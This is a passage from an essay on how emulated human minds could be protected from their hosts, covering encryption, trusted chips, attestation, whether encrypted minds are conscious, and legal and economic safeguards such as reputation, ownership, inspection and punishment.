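Storage is another difficulty, because present technology can't preserve a quantum one-time program for even a few days or weeks (Stambler 2025, *Cryptography without Long-Term Quantum Memory and Global Entanglement*). If the only copy of Ruth's secret decayed while she was paused, nobody could ever wake her. Stambler proposes having each step prepare the quantum token for the next, so no token needs to last long. But this relies on a component that accepts only non-quantum questions. Stambler suggests protected hardware or a trusted third party for that component, so Ruth would again have to trust a manufacturer or someone else.

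### What a host can still do

With a single timeline, Daniel gets one attempt at each conversation. If Ruth would give away her password in one conversation out of 1,000, he has a 0.1 percent chance of getting it, and a failed attempt leaves her warier than before. He could still practise on an AI model. Another of Christiano's readers worried that an attacker could train one on a digital person's past messages and use it to predict their replies. A model trained on Ruth's letters might not reveal her password, but it could help Daniel choose which letter to send.

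None of these schemes can make Daniel run the next step. He can stop between steps 41 and 42 for an hour or a century. He can also slow Ruth down by giving her less of the processor. If he takes away memory that she needs, the controller can't verify her state and stops running her, so he can't make her stupider by cutting her resources. A trusted device with a clock could sign the date along with each letter, and Ruth would then know how long she had been away, though she couldn't prevent the pause.

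Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two kinds of protected cloud hardware, are designed to stop a cloud company from reading or altering a customer's program, but they don't guarantee that the company will run it either. Such a guarantee would be hard to offer, because whoever owns the building can always cut the power.

Deletion is equally easy, and a single timeline gives Daniel more ways to do it. In the counter scheme, he can make every copy of Ruth's file useless without erasing any of them, by smashing the chip that signs her letters. If Clara does the signing, she can also make the copies useless, and so can anyone able to cut her connection.

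A kidnapper can still demand money for Ruth's file. A single timeline would make paying less futile, because the kidnapper could run nothing new once the transfer was complete. But it also gives the kidnapper more leverage, since the family may have no other way to get her back.

### Backups and copies on other hosts

One commenter on Christiano's proposal was more worried about deletion than abuse, and objected that a ban on reruns also disables backups. Suppose Clara kept last year's copy of Ruth's sealed file and tried to run it after Daniel's machine burned down. Under the ban, the controller would block this because it looks exactly like rewinding. Clara could bring the backup up to date by giving it every letter Ruth had received since, in the right order and with the original signatures, but a kidnapper is unlikely to hand over those records. Even if Clara had them all, she would need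 the signing device to sign the next new letter, and Daniel might have destroyed it.

Another commenter replied that an abusive host wouldn't run a sealed person at all, and that not being run is better than being enslaved. The objector agreed that this would stop, say, a cheap hosting company that secretly made its customers work, but argued that a host with no reason to run someone also has no reason to keep their file. The objector concluded that the scheme helps only against people who would enslave someone but wouldn't painlessly delete them, and doubted that there are many such people.

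There may be more hosts than the objector thought who would copy a person but not delete her. A company that Ruth pays for hosting has a reason to keep her running, but might also be tempted to copy her. Restricting her to a single timeline removes that temptation, and the company still earns its fee by running her. The objection is much stronger when the host is a thief, who loses nothing by deleting her. It also applies to fires, bankruptcies and broken disks, which can destroy her without anyone having a motive. Giving up ordinary backups might be acceptable to someone with a reliable host and good reason to fear kidnapping, but is probably a mistake for someone whose host is kind but careless.

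Ruth could allow an exception for emergencies. For example, the controller might accept an old backup if four out of five friends signed a statement that she was gone. She would lose everything since the backup, which could be ten years of her life. The friends could be wrong. If Daniel had only unplugged her, he could plug her back in after they restored the backup, and there would be two Ruths. He could also bribe four friends to sign, which would let him rewind her.

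Spreading copies across several hosts is safer for a sealed person than for one whose hosts can read her. Suppose each of three hosts independently has a 1 percent chance of going bad in a given year. The chance that all three go bad that year is one in a million, but the chance that at least one does is about 3 percent. If Ruth is unsealed, one bad host is enough for someone to torture a copy of her. Sealing her makes one bad host matter much less, and the other two can keep her alive.

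However, if each of those copies can receive different letters, Ruth no longer has a single timeline. If none of them can, the copies are useless once the signing device is gone. She could partly avoid both problems by spreading the signing devices across hosts as well as the files. If five hosts each have a counter device, and the controller runs step 41 only when at least three devices have signed the same letter for it, two hosts can disappear without killing her. Nobody can run two different letters at step 41, because that would take six signatures and each of the five devices signs only once per step.

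If two devices sign one letter, two sign another and the fifth signs neither, no letter gets three signatures and Ruth is stuck at step 41 permanently. To prevent this, the hosts would need a way to agree on each letter before any device signed it. Engineers who run databases across many machines have methods for this, some of which still work when a minority of the machines don't follow the protocol. But if three of the five hosts turned against Ruth, they could stop her from running by withholding their signatures, without altering her file.

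The table below lists the powers a host keeps under each form of protection if the cryptography holds, any keyholder is honest and nobody has broken the hardware. In the table, trusted hardware means a chip that runs the whole mind, without a secure home around it.

| Can the host still do this? | Homomorphic encryption | Trusted hardware | Secure home | Secure home with a single timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
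| Read the mind | No | No | No | No |
| Copy it and run both | Yes, but only the keyholder can read the replies | Not on another chip; on the same chip, yes, unless it keeps a counter | Yes | Only as an exact repeat |
| Rewind it | Yes, but only the keyholder can read the replies | Yes, unless the chip keeps a counter | Yes | Only as an exact repeat |
| Edit it | Crudely, without seeing the result | No | No | No |
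| Control its senses | Yes, without seeing the reaction | Yes | No, the host can only send messages | No, the host can only send messages |
| Pause it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow it down | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and ordinary backups won't run |

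## Can anyone check that an encrypted mind is protected, or that a person is there?

Suppose Ruth wakes up in a house and finds a letter from Daniel saying that he can no longer read her mind. She looks for evidence and finds that the locks work and that her computer displays a certificate from a maker of trusted chips. But if the letter is a lie, Daniel controls everything she senses, and he could have made the house, the locks and the certificate himself. The makers of the fictional Emma did much the same when they let her believe she had escaped.

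Ruth could find out that she has no privacy if, for example, Daniel mentioned something she had thought but never told anyone. If he never reveals anything like that, he may be unable to read her thoughts, or he may just be careful.

### What a person can check from inside

Ruth might trust arithmetic more than what she sees. She could check the certificate's signature in her head, though it would take a long time. To stop Daniel from substituting a false key, she could have memorised the chip maker's public key before her scan. He can find the key in her memory, but a public key doesn't help him forge a signature.

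But her mental arithmetic also runs on Daniel's machine. If he can edit her, he can change a digit or give her the feeling that the sum came out right. Farmer and colleagues found the same regress with mobile agents. Even if he left the calculation alone, it would prove only that a genuine chip signed the certificate. Daniel could own such a chip and show Ruth its certificate while running her on the ordinary computer beside it.

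Witham asked in 1993 whether an upload could verify its privacy, and he let readers assume that it could move into a humanoid robot with enough computing power. Ruth could then open the robot's casing and look at her own hardware. But she would first have to know that she was in a robot and not a simulation of one, and another copy of her might still be running on the old machine.

If Ruth really is in a sealed home, nobody can alter her state. Nobody can forge a letter from Clara either, if the home already holds Clara's public key. The secret key inside the home also lets Ruth sign her letters, so Clara will know they came from something that holds that key.

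Ruth can't tell from the signature on a letter how many copies of her are reading it, or whether she has read it before and been rewound. *Secure homes for digital people* concedes that an occupant who can be rewound "can't really trust the basic nature of their reality". A trusted counter would rule out most of this copying and rewinding, but Ruth would then depend on the counter's manufacturer.

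Ruth also can't use these checks to find out whether the home is sealed, because Daniel could make every check appear to succeed in an imitation home on an unprotected machine. Her reason to trust the home has to come from outside it, such as knowing that Clara examined the machine before sending her there.

### What a friend can check from outside

Clara can use attestation to examine Daniel's machine remotely. Suppose Ruth is about to move to a machine with a trusted chip, and Clara holds the key to Ruth's encrypted file.

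1. In the factory, the maker puts a private signing key in the chip, and signs the matching public key with the maker's own key.
2. Daniel loads the emulation software into the chip's protected memory.
3. Clara sends the chip a random number that she has never used before.
4. The chip computes a hash of the software, known as a measurement. It also creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside.
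5. The chip signs the measurement, Clara's number and the fresh public key together. Daniel forwards the result to Clara.
6. Clara checks the maker's signature on the chip's key and the chip's signature on the message. She makes sure that the number is hers, so that Daniel can't be reusing an old message, and that the measurement matches the software she approved.
7. If everything is in order, she encrypts Ruth's key with the fresh public key and sends it. Only that chip can decrypt it.

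If Daniel had added one line to the software to save Ruth's thoughts to a disk, the measurement would be different and Clara would withhold the key. The method works for Clara because she checks the measurement on a computer that Daniel doesn't control. When Ruth wakes up, she can reason that nobody could have opened her file outside the chip, if Clara was careful and there was no other copy.

A measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so someone Clara trusts needs to have read the code. The measurement also describes the software only as Daniel loaded it, so it won't reveal whether he later finds a bug that lets him take control of the program.

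Clara also has to trust the chip's maker. According to *Zero Trust Execution Environments*, a blog post by Flashbots, a research group in the blockchain industry, a user has to assume that nobody kept a copy of the secret keys in the chip, that the service that certifies chips certifies only real ones, and that nobody hid a deliberate flaw in the hardware. Flashbots knew of only one secure chip whose designers had tried to defend the user against people in the supply chain.

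With a dishonest maker's help, Daniel wouldn't need a chip. The maker could certify a signing key that Daniel keeps on his laptop. The laptop could then sign the measurement of the approved software while running something else, and all of Clara's checks would succeed.

Even if its maker is honest, the chip may not withstand an attack by someone who has it in his basement. According to Flashbots, the designers of fast server chips don't try to stop attackers with physical access, so customers in effect have to trust the cloud company. Smart cards and similar devices resist such attacks better but are far too slow to run a mind. They might still help protect Ruth if she ran under homomorphic encryption and her friends split the decryption key among several such devices from different makers. One dishonest maker would then get only a useless fragment of the key.

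### The first copy

Attestation protects only the file that Clara sends. Ruth has lived on Daniel's server for forty years, and if he saved her every night, he has more than 14,000 readable snapshots. Encrypting her today creates a new file, but Daniel can still do anything to the old snapshots that a host can do to a readable mind.

The old snapshots also endanger the encrypted Ruth. Daniel can test thousands of letters on last month's unencrypted copy, rewinding her after each one, and send the most persuasive letter to the encrypted Ruth. Restricting the encrypted Ruth to a single timeline doesn't prevent this, because he tests the letters on the old copy.

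A person who hasn't been scanned yet can avoid this problem if the steps happen in the right order. The scan comes first and must take place among people they trust, because the microscope's images are a readable record of the brain. The scanner could limit how many people see the images by encrypting each one immediately for a chip that Clara has already checked. The software that turns the images into an emulation could run inside the same kind of chip. Engineers would probably object, because if the first version of someone woke up unable to speak, they would want to look inside to find out why.

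Once the emulation works, the person's friends should encrypt it before it reaches the host. They then have to destroy the images, the test versions and any spare keys. They also have to destroy what is left of the brain, since someone could scan the preserved slices again.

Witnesses can watch the slices burn, but nobody can prove to outsiders that no copy survives. Copying a file leaves no mark on the original, and the copy is identical. Christiano tells the person to distribute the sealed home and "hopefully destroy" any unprotected copies.

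Encrypting the images early could reduce the problem. If one chip held the only key to all the images, it could erase the key, making every encrypted copy useless, and sign a statement that it had done so. Flashbots discusses such provable deletion for blockchain keys. Outsiders would still have to trust the chip's maker and everyone who had been alone with the slices.

### Whether an encrypted mind is conscious

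These precautions would be pointless if an encrypted emulation had no experiences. Ruth might then in effect die when Clara encrypted her, even though the calculation would still produce letters in her style.

Participants in a mailing-list discussion considered this problem in 2017 with a thought experiment. You give someone an encrypted file of your brain's state. Without the key, they use homomorphic encryption to run it through a year of simulated life and send it back. You decrypt the file and find a brain with a year of new memories. If someone lived through that year, a mind experienced its own thoughts without having the key to them. If nobody did, the brain remembers experiences that never happened, unless decrypting the file somehow created them afterwards.

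The participants also asked what would happen if the key had been lost before the year began. One replied that nothing would change for the person inside, but said they would still refuse the procedure because they feared never reaching the intended destination.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, describes a version by a former student, Andy Drucker, in which the only key is in another galaxy. In jessicata (2025), *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, this becomes a step-by-step argument. The author, whose real name is Jessica Taylor, is a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The first ten steps are roughly these:

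| Step | Claim | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | There are facts about physics, about minds and about the reality behind both | Someone who thinks minds don't exist, or that no complete physics is possible |
| 4 | Each physical state of the world goes with exactly one mental state | Someone who believes in souls, or in physical duplicates of people that lack consciousness |
| 5 | A digital computer running a program can be conscious | Someone who thinks only living tissue can be |
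| 6 | Secure homomorphic encryption is physically possible | Someone who expects a fast way to break every such scheme |
| 7 | A conscious program is still conscious when encrypted, if the key is nearby | Someone who thinks ordinary programs can be conscious but encrypted ones can't |
| 8 | Moving the key further away makes no difference | Someone who thinks consciousness fades or stops as the key moves away |
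| 9 | Destroying the distant key makes no difference | Someone who thinks a mind can depend on distant events that don't affect its behaviour |
| 10 | The encrypted mind knows things that nobody could feasibly work out from the physical facts | Someone who doubts that it knows anything, or thinks its thoughts depend on how the key was made long ago |

The case for step 7 is that encryption is one more layer between a program and the hardware, like the software that lets one computer imitate another. Suppose an employer encrypts its emulated workers and decrypts only the finished work, hoping to get the work done without anyone experiencing it. The work might include essays on what consciousness is like, and it would be surprising if encryption removed the experience but left the essays unchanged.

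A thought experiment supports step 8. Someone moves the key away one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year off. If consciousness stopped at some distance, someone could run the program with the key beyond that distance, bring the key back afterwards and obtain the results of conscious thought even though none had taken place. Similarly, for step 9, if someone destroyed the key and a stranger later guessed it, it would be odd for the guess to switch the digital person's consciousness back on.

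How much of this argument Ruth needs depends on how she is protected. A trusted chip decrypts her and computes on ordinary numbers, so if unencrypted emulations are conscious, she has no new reason to worry that she isn't. In a secure home, the key is inside the program and she needs step 7. If Clara keeps the key in another city, Ruth also needs step 8. Someone who doubts step 7 might prefer a chip, even though they would have to trust its maker.

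*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) offers a possible reason to reject step 7. The paper defends simulated minds against the objection that simulated water isn't wet, but it requires that the states that make up the mind be real distinctions in the machine, which affect how it responds when disturbed. It isn't enough that an observer can find a clever code that reads a mind into the machine.

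It is unclear whether an encrypted mind meets this condition. If someone flips a random bit in Ruth's encrypted file, the result may decrypt to nonsense rather than to a small change in one neuron. But if Daniel adds an encrypted 1 to a neuron's encrypted voltage, everything that follows changes as if the voltage had gone up, even if nobody decrypts it. This suggests that the distinctions are in the machine, although they are very hard to find without the key. Kanai and Ma also hold that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify the structure it lacks, and it isn't obvious what structure encryption would remove.

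Vanessa Kosoy gives another reason for doubt in a comment on Aaronson's blog post *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. On Kosoy's theory, the universe runs a program only if physical history would have been different had the program's outputs been different, judged by what the person in question can work out. Without the key, she can't connect her possible choices to the machine's states, which look random to her, so she should expect to have no experiences inside the encryption. Kosoy says there may be an exception for someone who knows the key. If so, Ruth might stay conscious by memorising the number that serves as the key, which is hard to believe.

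Aaronson explores the idea that a conscious system must keep irreversibly amplifying microscopic events into lasting records, perhaps in a way that nobody can copy. If so, an encrypted brain simulation might not be conscious, though Aaronson doesn't claim to know that the idea is right. An ordinary emulation that anyone can back up and restore probably wouldn't be conscious either, so the idea is really an objection to step 5.

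In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Wegloop and Vach use encryption to argue that no simulated mind could be conscious. Their argument relies on messages that decrypt to different things under different keys. In a toy cipher where decrypting means dividing by the key and taking the remainder, 17 decrypts to 2 with the key 5 and to 3 with the key 7. Doubling 17 gives 34, which decrypts to 4 with the key 5 and to 6 with the key 7, so one calculation has doubled both hidden numbers.

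On a larger scale, one encrypted file could contain a simulated person answering a question under one key and the same person watching a cat play with yarn under the other. A single run would simulate both scenes. If a simulation has whatever experience its behaviour suggests, the run must have two different experiences at once. Wegloop and Vach consider this a contradiction and conclude that nobody can simulate consciousness.

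The obvious reply is that the run produces two experiences, just as a computer can run two programs. The paper objects that a great many ordinary physical processes would then produce experiences too, because people can interpret almost anything as a computation. But the toy cipher needs no far-fetched interpretation, since each encrypted number actually stores both hidden numbers. The cipher is also simplified and insecure, and with a real scheme a second mind is very unlikely to appear by accident. Even a million-bit key allows at most 2^1,000,000 decryptions, while a one-petabyte file has 2^8,000,000,000,000,000 possible contents, so nearly every wrong key would produce noise.

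Most of the published replies to jessicata concern the last two steps. If the encrypted Ruth is thinking about Clara, she knows it, but someone who knew the position of every particle in Daniel's machine couldn't feasibly work it out. Step 11 gives three possible explanations. Even complete knowledge of reality might not let anyone efficiently work out what she is thinking, the reality beneath physics might have more computing power than physics does, or that reality might contain information that physics leaves out. jessicata favours the last two, which would make strict physicalism false.

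J Bostock, the first commenter, finds the first explanation the most natural, and sees no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make its contents easy to compute. Another commenter compares the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The state of the air and light fixes how a rainbow looks to someone, even if nobody could efficiently calculate this from the particles. The reply was that the two cases need the same explanation, and encryption only makes the problem harder to overlook. The commenter seems right that a fact can depend entirely on physics and still be infeasible to calculate. Ruth could be conscious whichever explanation is correct.

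### What an outsider sees

Even someone certain that encrypted people can be conscious can't find one by inspecting a computer. *Representation biases* (2025), a paper on what researchers can learn from a system's internal patterns, uses homomorphic encryption as its extreme case, in which no visible pattern reveals what the machine is computing. Aaronson notes that in Drucker's thought experiment, the program's state looks like random bits to everyone in the galaxy without the key.

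Daniel can still see how large the file is and how much electricity the machine uses. Under homomorphic encryption, his machine has to apply the update rule, so he also knows the rule and can tell that he is running brain-emulation software. But he can't tell whether the file contains Ruth or random numbers an engineer used to test the system. Obfuscation could hide the software's purpose as well.

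A kidnapper could therefore pass off a petabyte of noise as Ruth and sell it to her family. A host could also mistake a person's file for noise and delete it to free space. If the program sends letters, Clara can ask it about things that only Ruth would know. But a good imitation might pass that test, and a person who has chosen silence would fail it. A valid signature from the home's key shows which sealed program sent a letter, but not whether that program contains a person.

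One way to find out would be to run an observer's mind under the same encryption. Aaronson describes a thought experiment by Daniel Gottesman in which Alice wants to read some encrypted emails without the key. She uploads her brain, encrypts the upload with the public key and has a computer run it together with the emails. If encrypted minds are conscious, Alice can now read the emails. She could look for Ruth in the same way, but nobody outside could read her report unless the keyholder decrypted it. The computer could bring her back by running the calculation in reverse, but she would then forget what she had seen.

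If homomorphic encryption were Ruth's only protection, Daniel could use this method to send in a torturer. The torturer could read and react to her thoughts, though Daniel would never learn what happened. A secure home would keep the torturer out, because its controller accepts only the correct update rule.

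## What could protect a digital person from its host without encryption?

Christiano, who designed the secure home, expects few digital people ever to live in one and thinks most will rely on trust. Wilhelm and colleagues asked what such trust could rest on when someone sends a software agent to a stranger's machine. They ask the host to publish a policy, a set of rules for how it will behave in every situation, and they define trust as the belief that the host will keep to its policy. Daniel's policy might be that he will never read, copy or pause Ruth. She can judge for herself whether those rules are good enough, but she also needs a reason to believe that he will follow them. Wilhelm and colleagues found four possible grounds:

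- Blind trust: the user has only the host's word.
- Reputation: the host is well known and would lose far more business than it could gain by cheating, if anyone found out.
- Control and punishment: the law makes cheating unprofitable. The user then trusts the law and those who enforce it more than the host.
- Policy enforcement: the host can't break the rules because the technology prevents it.

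They advise against blind trust for anything important and prefer enforcement, which they thought required tamper-proof hardware.

A chip could enforce some rules on a host without encrypting anything. One commenter on Christiano's proposal suggested loading a person into a chip and then blowing a fuse, so that nobody outside could ever write to its memory again. The person could still learn, because the chip's update rule would go on changing the memory. Daniel could no longer edit Ruth or reset her to an earlier state on that chip. But he could still switch the chip off, and if it let him read her memory, he could copy it to an ordinary machine and edit or reset the copy there.

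### Promises and reputations

Ruth has some reason to trust Daniel, because she knew him before her scan. He could have lied to her then, but he couldn't change her memories. Everything she has learned about him since has passed through his machine, so her evidence from before the scan is more reliable than anything from the forty years after it. That earlier evidence doesn't help her judge whoever inherits the server.

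A hosting company has more to lose than Daniel does. Suppose it has 100,000 customers and earns $1,000 a year from each. If it sold one customer's secrets for $1 million and half the others left, it would lose $50 million a year. But customers would leave only if somebody discovered the sale, and Wilhelm and colleagues identify this dependence on discovery as the main weakness of reputation as a protection.

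Mistreatment is especially hard to discover when the customers are digital people. A hotel guest can go home and complain, but a digital person's complaint has to leave through the host's machine. The host could rewrite the complaint, or edit the person so that they sincerely praise the host. Someone choosing a host should therefore rely on outside inspections rather than on what its residents say.

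A company's concern for its reputation may not restrain its staff either. Wilhelm and colleagues note that insiders commit many abuses of confidential data for their own benefit. Fewer people know about such abuses, and a court has to decide whether to punish the employee, the negligent company or both. *The Future of Slavery* describes a similar problem on estates with distant owners. Local managers were rewarded more for immediate output, which encouraged them to work slaves to death even when this hurt the owner in the long run.

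A new host has no reputation, and can't earn one until some customers trust it blindly. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest that it buy tamper-proof machines from an established manufacturer. They imagine several hundred manufacturers and several million hosts, so experts could watch the manufacturers much more closely than the hosts. A manufacturer never handles the customers' data, and would gain nothing from a faulty machine unless a host bribed it.

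A host's wish to keep its good reputation stops protecting its customers when the company is about to close. A bankrupt host may still have all their files, but it has no future business to lose.

### Owning the machine

A reader asked Christiano why digital people wouldn't keep physical control of their hardware, as biological people do with their brains. He answered that this is "plan A". If Ruth controls the machine she runs on, she is her own host, and nobody else decides whether she keeps running.

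A digital person needs control in practice, not only formally, including over the software. A supplier that can install updates without her approval can change the update rule F and therefore change her.

Ruth also needs some way to guard the machine. A robot body would let her lock the door herself, but someone could steal the body, especially if it were small enough to fit in a pocket. Hanson calculated in 1994 that, with nanomechanical computers, a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could carry a mind running about 260 times faster than a biological one.

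Price is another obstacle. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and supporting utilities. Few people could save much on such wages. They could borrow, but Hanson's 1994 article imagines copies who run out of money and are "evicted" from their brains and bodies.

A lender who can evict Ruth from her own brain can pause or delete her, which owning the brain was supposed to prevent. *The Future of Slavery* estimated that about 0.3 percent of the world's population was enslaved in 2016, mostly through debt. A law could forbid lenders to repossess a running brain, but they would then charge more or refuse to lend.

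Ruth could also buy a cheaper machine and run more slowly, since at half speed she would need about half the hardware. She would fall behind her friends, but she would not depend on a host.

Even people who can afford a private machine may prefer to share a building, because signals take time to travel. A conversation feels natural only if the reply can arrive within the listener's reaction time. If r is a biological person's reaction time, k is how many times faster the digital person runs, and c is the speed of light, the greatest comfortable distance is:

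d = c·r / 2k

With a reaction time of a tenth of a second, d is 15,000 kilometres for someone running at ordinary speed, which covers most of the Earth. It falls to 15 kilometres at a thousand times ordinary speed, which Hanson expects to be typical, and to 15 metres at a million times. Two friends running at a thousand times ordinary speed, 300 kilometres apart, would wait at least two subjective seconds for every reply.

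Ruth could therefore live in a farmhouse almost anywhere if she and her friends ran at ordinary speed. If they ran a thousand times faster, she would have to speed up and move to the city to spend time with them. Hanson imagines such cities as dense and hot, with cooling pipes filling about half their volume. Ruth might own her chips there as people own flats, with a company running the building's power, cooling and network. The company couldn't read or edit her without breaking into her chips, but it could pause her by cutting the power. Christiano accepts that living this close together would probably leave people dependent on someone else's infrastructure.

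### Living with one's own copies

If Ruth has to share a machine, she might choose to share it with other copies of herself. Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan, and expects members to trust their clan more than people now trust their families or identical twins. He expects clans to raise money, bear legal liability and negotiate wages together. A clan could also buy a data centre and host its own members.

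Copies of a person have a selfish reason to protect one another. Bostrom and Shulman point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find psychological weaknesses, then use the results against all the other copies. If one copy of Ruth sold another to a stranger, the stranger could learn how to manipulate the seller too. But if the data centre's guards are also copies of Ruth, a trick that works on one of them may work on them all.

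A shared past doesn't guarantee kindness either. Hanson expected some clans of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. Copies begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences. After fifty years, the Ruth who manages the data centre may have little sympathy for a Ruth who is behind with the rent. If the law holds a clan liable for each member's crimes, the manager also has a reason to read the members' minds.

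A loyal clan could still be dangerous for one of its members. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task. He thinks their clans would see this as choosing not to remember the task rather than as death. A copy who changed her mind about ending during the task might find that every possible host in the clan disagreed with her.

Two copies could host each other, so that each would have something to lose by misbehaving. But this rewards whoever acts first, since a paused host can't retaliate. They would need a third party able to restart the victim.

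### Moving to another host

A host that can lose Ruth to a competitor has a reason to treat her well. Similarly, *The Future of Slavery* argues that slaves under the milder arrangements differed from free workers mainly in how hard it was for them to change jobs.

Chomanski would use this kind of competition to protect emulations. Those who earn money could pay firms to protect them and switch firms if the service was poor. The firms would also look for badly treated emulations, because each one would be a potential customer. Governments could compete in the same way if emulations were free to choose their citizenship and pay taxes wherever they were safest.

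Daniel can block any request Ruth makes, so the right to leave protects her much better if someone else can start the move. Before moving in, Ruth could make Daniel sign a contract that lets a protection firm enter his server room without warning. The firm would bring its own equipment, ask Ruth privately whether she wanted to go, and take her file to another host if she said yes or if it found her switched off.

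Daniel might have edited Ruth to say no. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. The firm could run a version of Ruth saved before the move, show her what the present Ruth has become and ask what she thinks. But a trustworthy host would have to store and run the earlier Ruth, and a disagreement between the two wouldn't prove tampering, because a person can change her mind about leaving on her own.

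A firm with a key to the server room could abuse Ruth too. Chomanski answers that she could then hire another firm, but at the wages Hanson expects she may have little money for it, and someone who can't work has nothing to offer. Emulated animals can't hire a firm either, because they can't sign contracts, so Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue for them and keep part of the damages. The same rule could help a person whose host has paused them. Chomanski admits that such plaintiffs would profit from abuse, and suggests that companies insuring hosts against lawsuits might work to prevent the abuse.

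Even after a successful move, an earlier Ruth may still be on Daniel's server.

### Inspection and punishment

Suppose that a host can make $1 million by secretly selling the labour of a copy of Ruth, and that the penalty is $20 million. If p is the chance of getting caught, a host who cares only about the average financial result has no reason to do it when:

p × $20 million > $1 million

The chance of detection therefore has to exceed 5 percent. At 1 percent, the expected penalty is $200,000, and the host makes a net gain of $800,000 on average.

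The government could raise the penalty above $100 million, but this wouldn't deter a host that doesn't have $100 million. To deter a host with only $2 million to lose, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 percent. Prison might help, though Wilhelm and colleagues observe that someone with little to lose may readily risk some years there for a large gain.

Hidden copies make even 5 percent hard to reach. If a factory owner locks up a worker, the worker's family may notice the absence, but when a host copies Ruth, the original goes on answering her letters and doesn't know she has been copied. If inspectors arrive, the host can delete the copy, who is both the victim and the main witness.

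The profit also grows with the number of copies. If ten copies earn $10 million and the penalty stays at $20 million, the chance of detection must exceed 50 percent to deter the host, so the law would have to set a separate penalty for each copy. In his blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson imagines an emulation that costs $10 a year to make when the market wage is $100. A million hidden copies would bring in $90 million a year. He thinks finding them might require continually inspecting every object that could contain a computer. He would rather rely on low wages to make slavery unprofitable, though free emulations would then be poor too.

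Others are more willing to have hosts inspected. Wilhelm and colleagues doubted that even honest companies would accept complete transparency, and suggested that specialist firms make frequent, thorough checks instead. Bostrom and Shulman think that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They suggest something like child protection services. The inspector could be a digital mind that examines everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories. If its source code were public, anyone could check how it works.

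Chomanski adds that protection firms might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use. This should work better for finding a warehouse with a million slaves than a basement with one prisoner.

Chomanski is pessimistic about official inspectors, citing studies in which mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Inspection might still deter a company that weighs profits against fines, since abusive parents seldom make such calculations. But teachers and doctors can see an abused child, while a digital person may be visible only to the host.

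The inspectors would also need political support. Besides the prejudice that Caplan expects, they could face indifference. Chomanski doubts that voters would bother to find out how well the government was protecting emulations. People who wanted to make emulations for money or prestige would have a much stronger reason to influence the rules.

Even a well-run system of punishment acts only after the crime. Wilhelm and colleagues cite the collapse of Barings Bank, whose officials had trusted their trader, as an example of damage that can't be repaired. The harm done by torture can't be repaired either. If inspectors find a copy of Ruth who has suffered for a subjective century, a court can fine the host and compensate her. It could also offer to replace her with a snapshot from before the torture, but that would not undo the suffering, and it would erase the woman who lived through it.

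### Thieves and stolen computing time

Most of these protections depend on the host being lawful, with customers, contracts and an address. Someone who steals Ruth's file has no reputation to lose and no contract with her. She can't move to a competitor, and the thief can be punished only if the police find out who it is. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

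The thief needs Ruth's file and a machine to run it on. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the safety of brain emulation depends heavily on whether owners can protect their computers and computing time. They think emulation is comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in processor time, but that its arrival is more likely to destabilise the world if processor time is easy to steal. Their main concern is catastrophe, including upheaval in world politics, more than the fate of a single captive.

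Eckersley and Sandberg make a similar argument about openness. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, publishing the technology should make it safer, but if deep insecurity is unavoidable, publishing it may increase the danger. They tentatively favour open research and free software, because there are some arguments that security is achievable.

Theft of processor time would also undermine the hope that low wages will prevent slavery. Suppose an emulation costs $10 a year to run and earns $10 a year. A slave owner who pays for the hardware makes nothing, but a thief who runs the emulation on other people's computers keeps all $10, and can do the same with a million copies. The police might then find the victims on machines whose owners knew nothing about them.

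Better computer security would make this harder, but it wouldn't protect Ruth from Daniel, because ordinary security protects a machine's owner from outsiders and Daniel is the owner. If Ruth owned the machine, the same security measures would protect her from both Daniel and thieves.

### A guardian for everyone

One commenter on Christiano's proposal thought people wouldn't have to solve this problem, because a superintelligent AI that shared their values and controlled the world could prevent anyone from tampering with anyone else. It could search every computer for hidden copies, restart people whose hosts had paused them and keep backups in case of fire.

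A serious argument for wanting something this powerful is based on Bostrom and Shulman's warning that wars and revolutions might keep happening at their historical rate, but measured in the time of fast digital minds. If a society running at a thousand times ordinary speed has a revolution once a century by its own clocks, Ruth, running at ordinary speed, would live through one about every five weeks, and few hosts or courts would last long enough to protect her.

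But a guardian able to stop every host would have a host's powers over everybody, including people who owned their machines. Ruth would depend on its goodwill as she once depended on Daniel's, and she would have no other host to move to. Its makers would also have to get its values right, since nobody would be strong enough to correct it.

Bostrom and Shulman want several parts of society to jointly supervise any autonomous AI security force, so that no one can use it to seize power. They also discuss AIs that might enforce a treaty between rivals. The rivals could build such an AI together, in a form that both understood. Or the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side inspect it, which makes it harder for the more skilled side to hide a back door. The second option fails if the less skilled side can't design a capable enforcer.

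Exact copying could keep such an enforcer committed to its purpose for a very long time. Bostrom and Shulman note that this purpose might be minority rights or tyranny. A guardian that divided its powers among several independent systems would be easier to restrain, but those systems would have to agree before rescuing anyone.

### Pausing and deletion

Encryption leaves a host free to pause or delete a person, while most of the alternatives restrain those powers better than they restrain secret copying:

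| Protection | Pausing and deletion | Reading and secret copying |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Restrains an established company if friends notice that a customer is missing | Restrains little, because customers rarely find out |
| Owning the machine | Removes the host's power, though a power cut can still cause a pause | Removes the host's power as long as nobody else gets in |
| A clan as host | Depends on the clan's customs | Gives members a reason to keep outsiders away, but the clan can still look |
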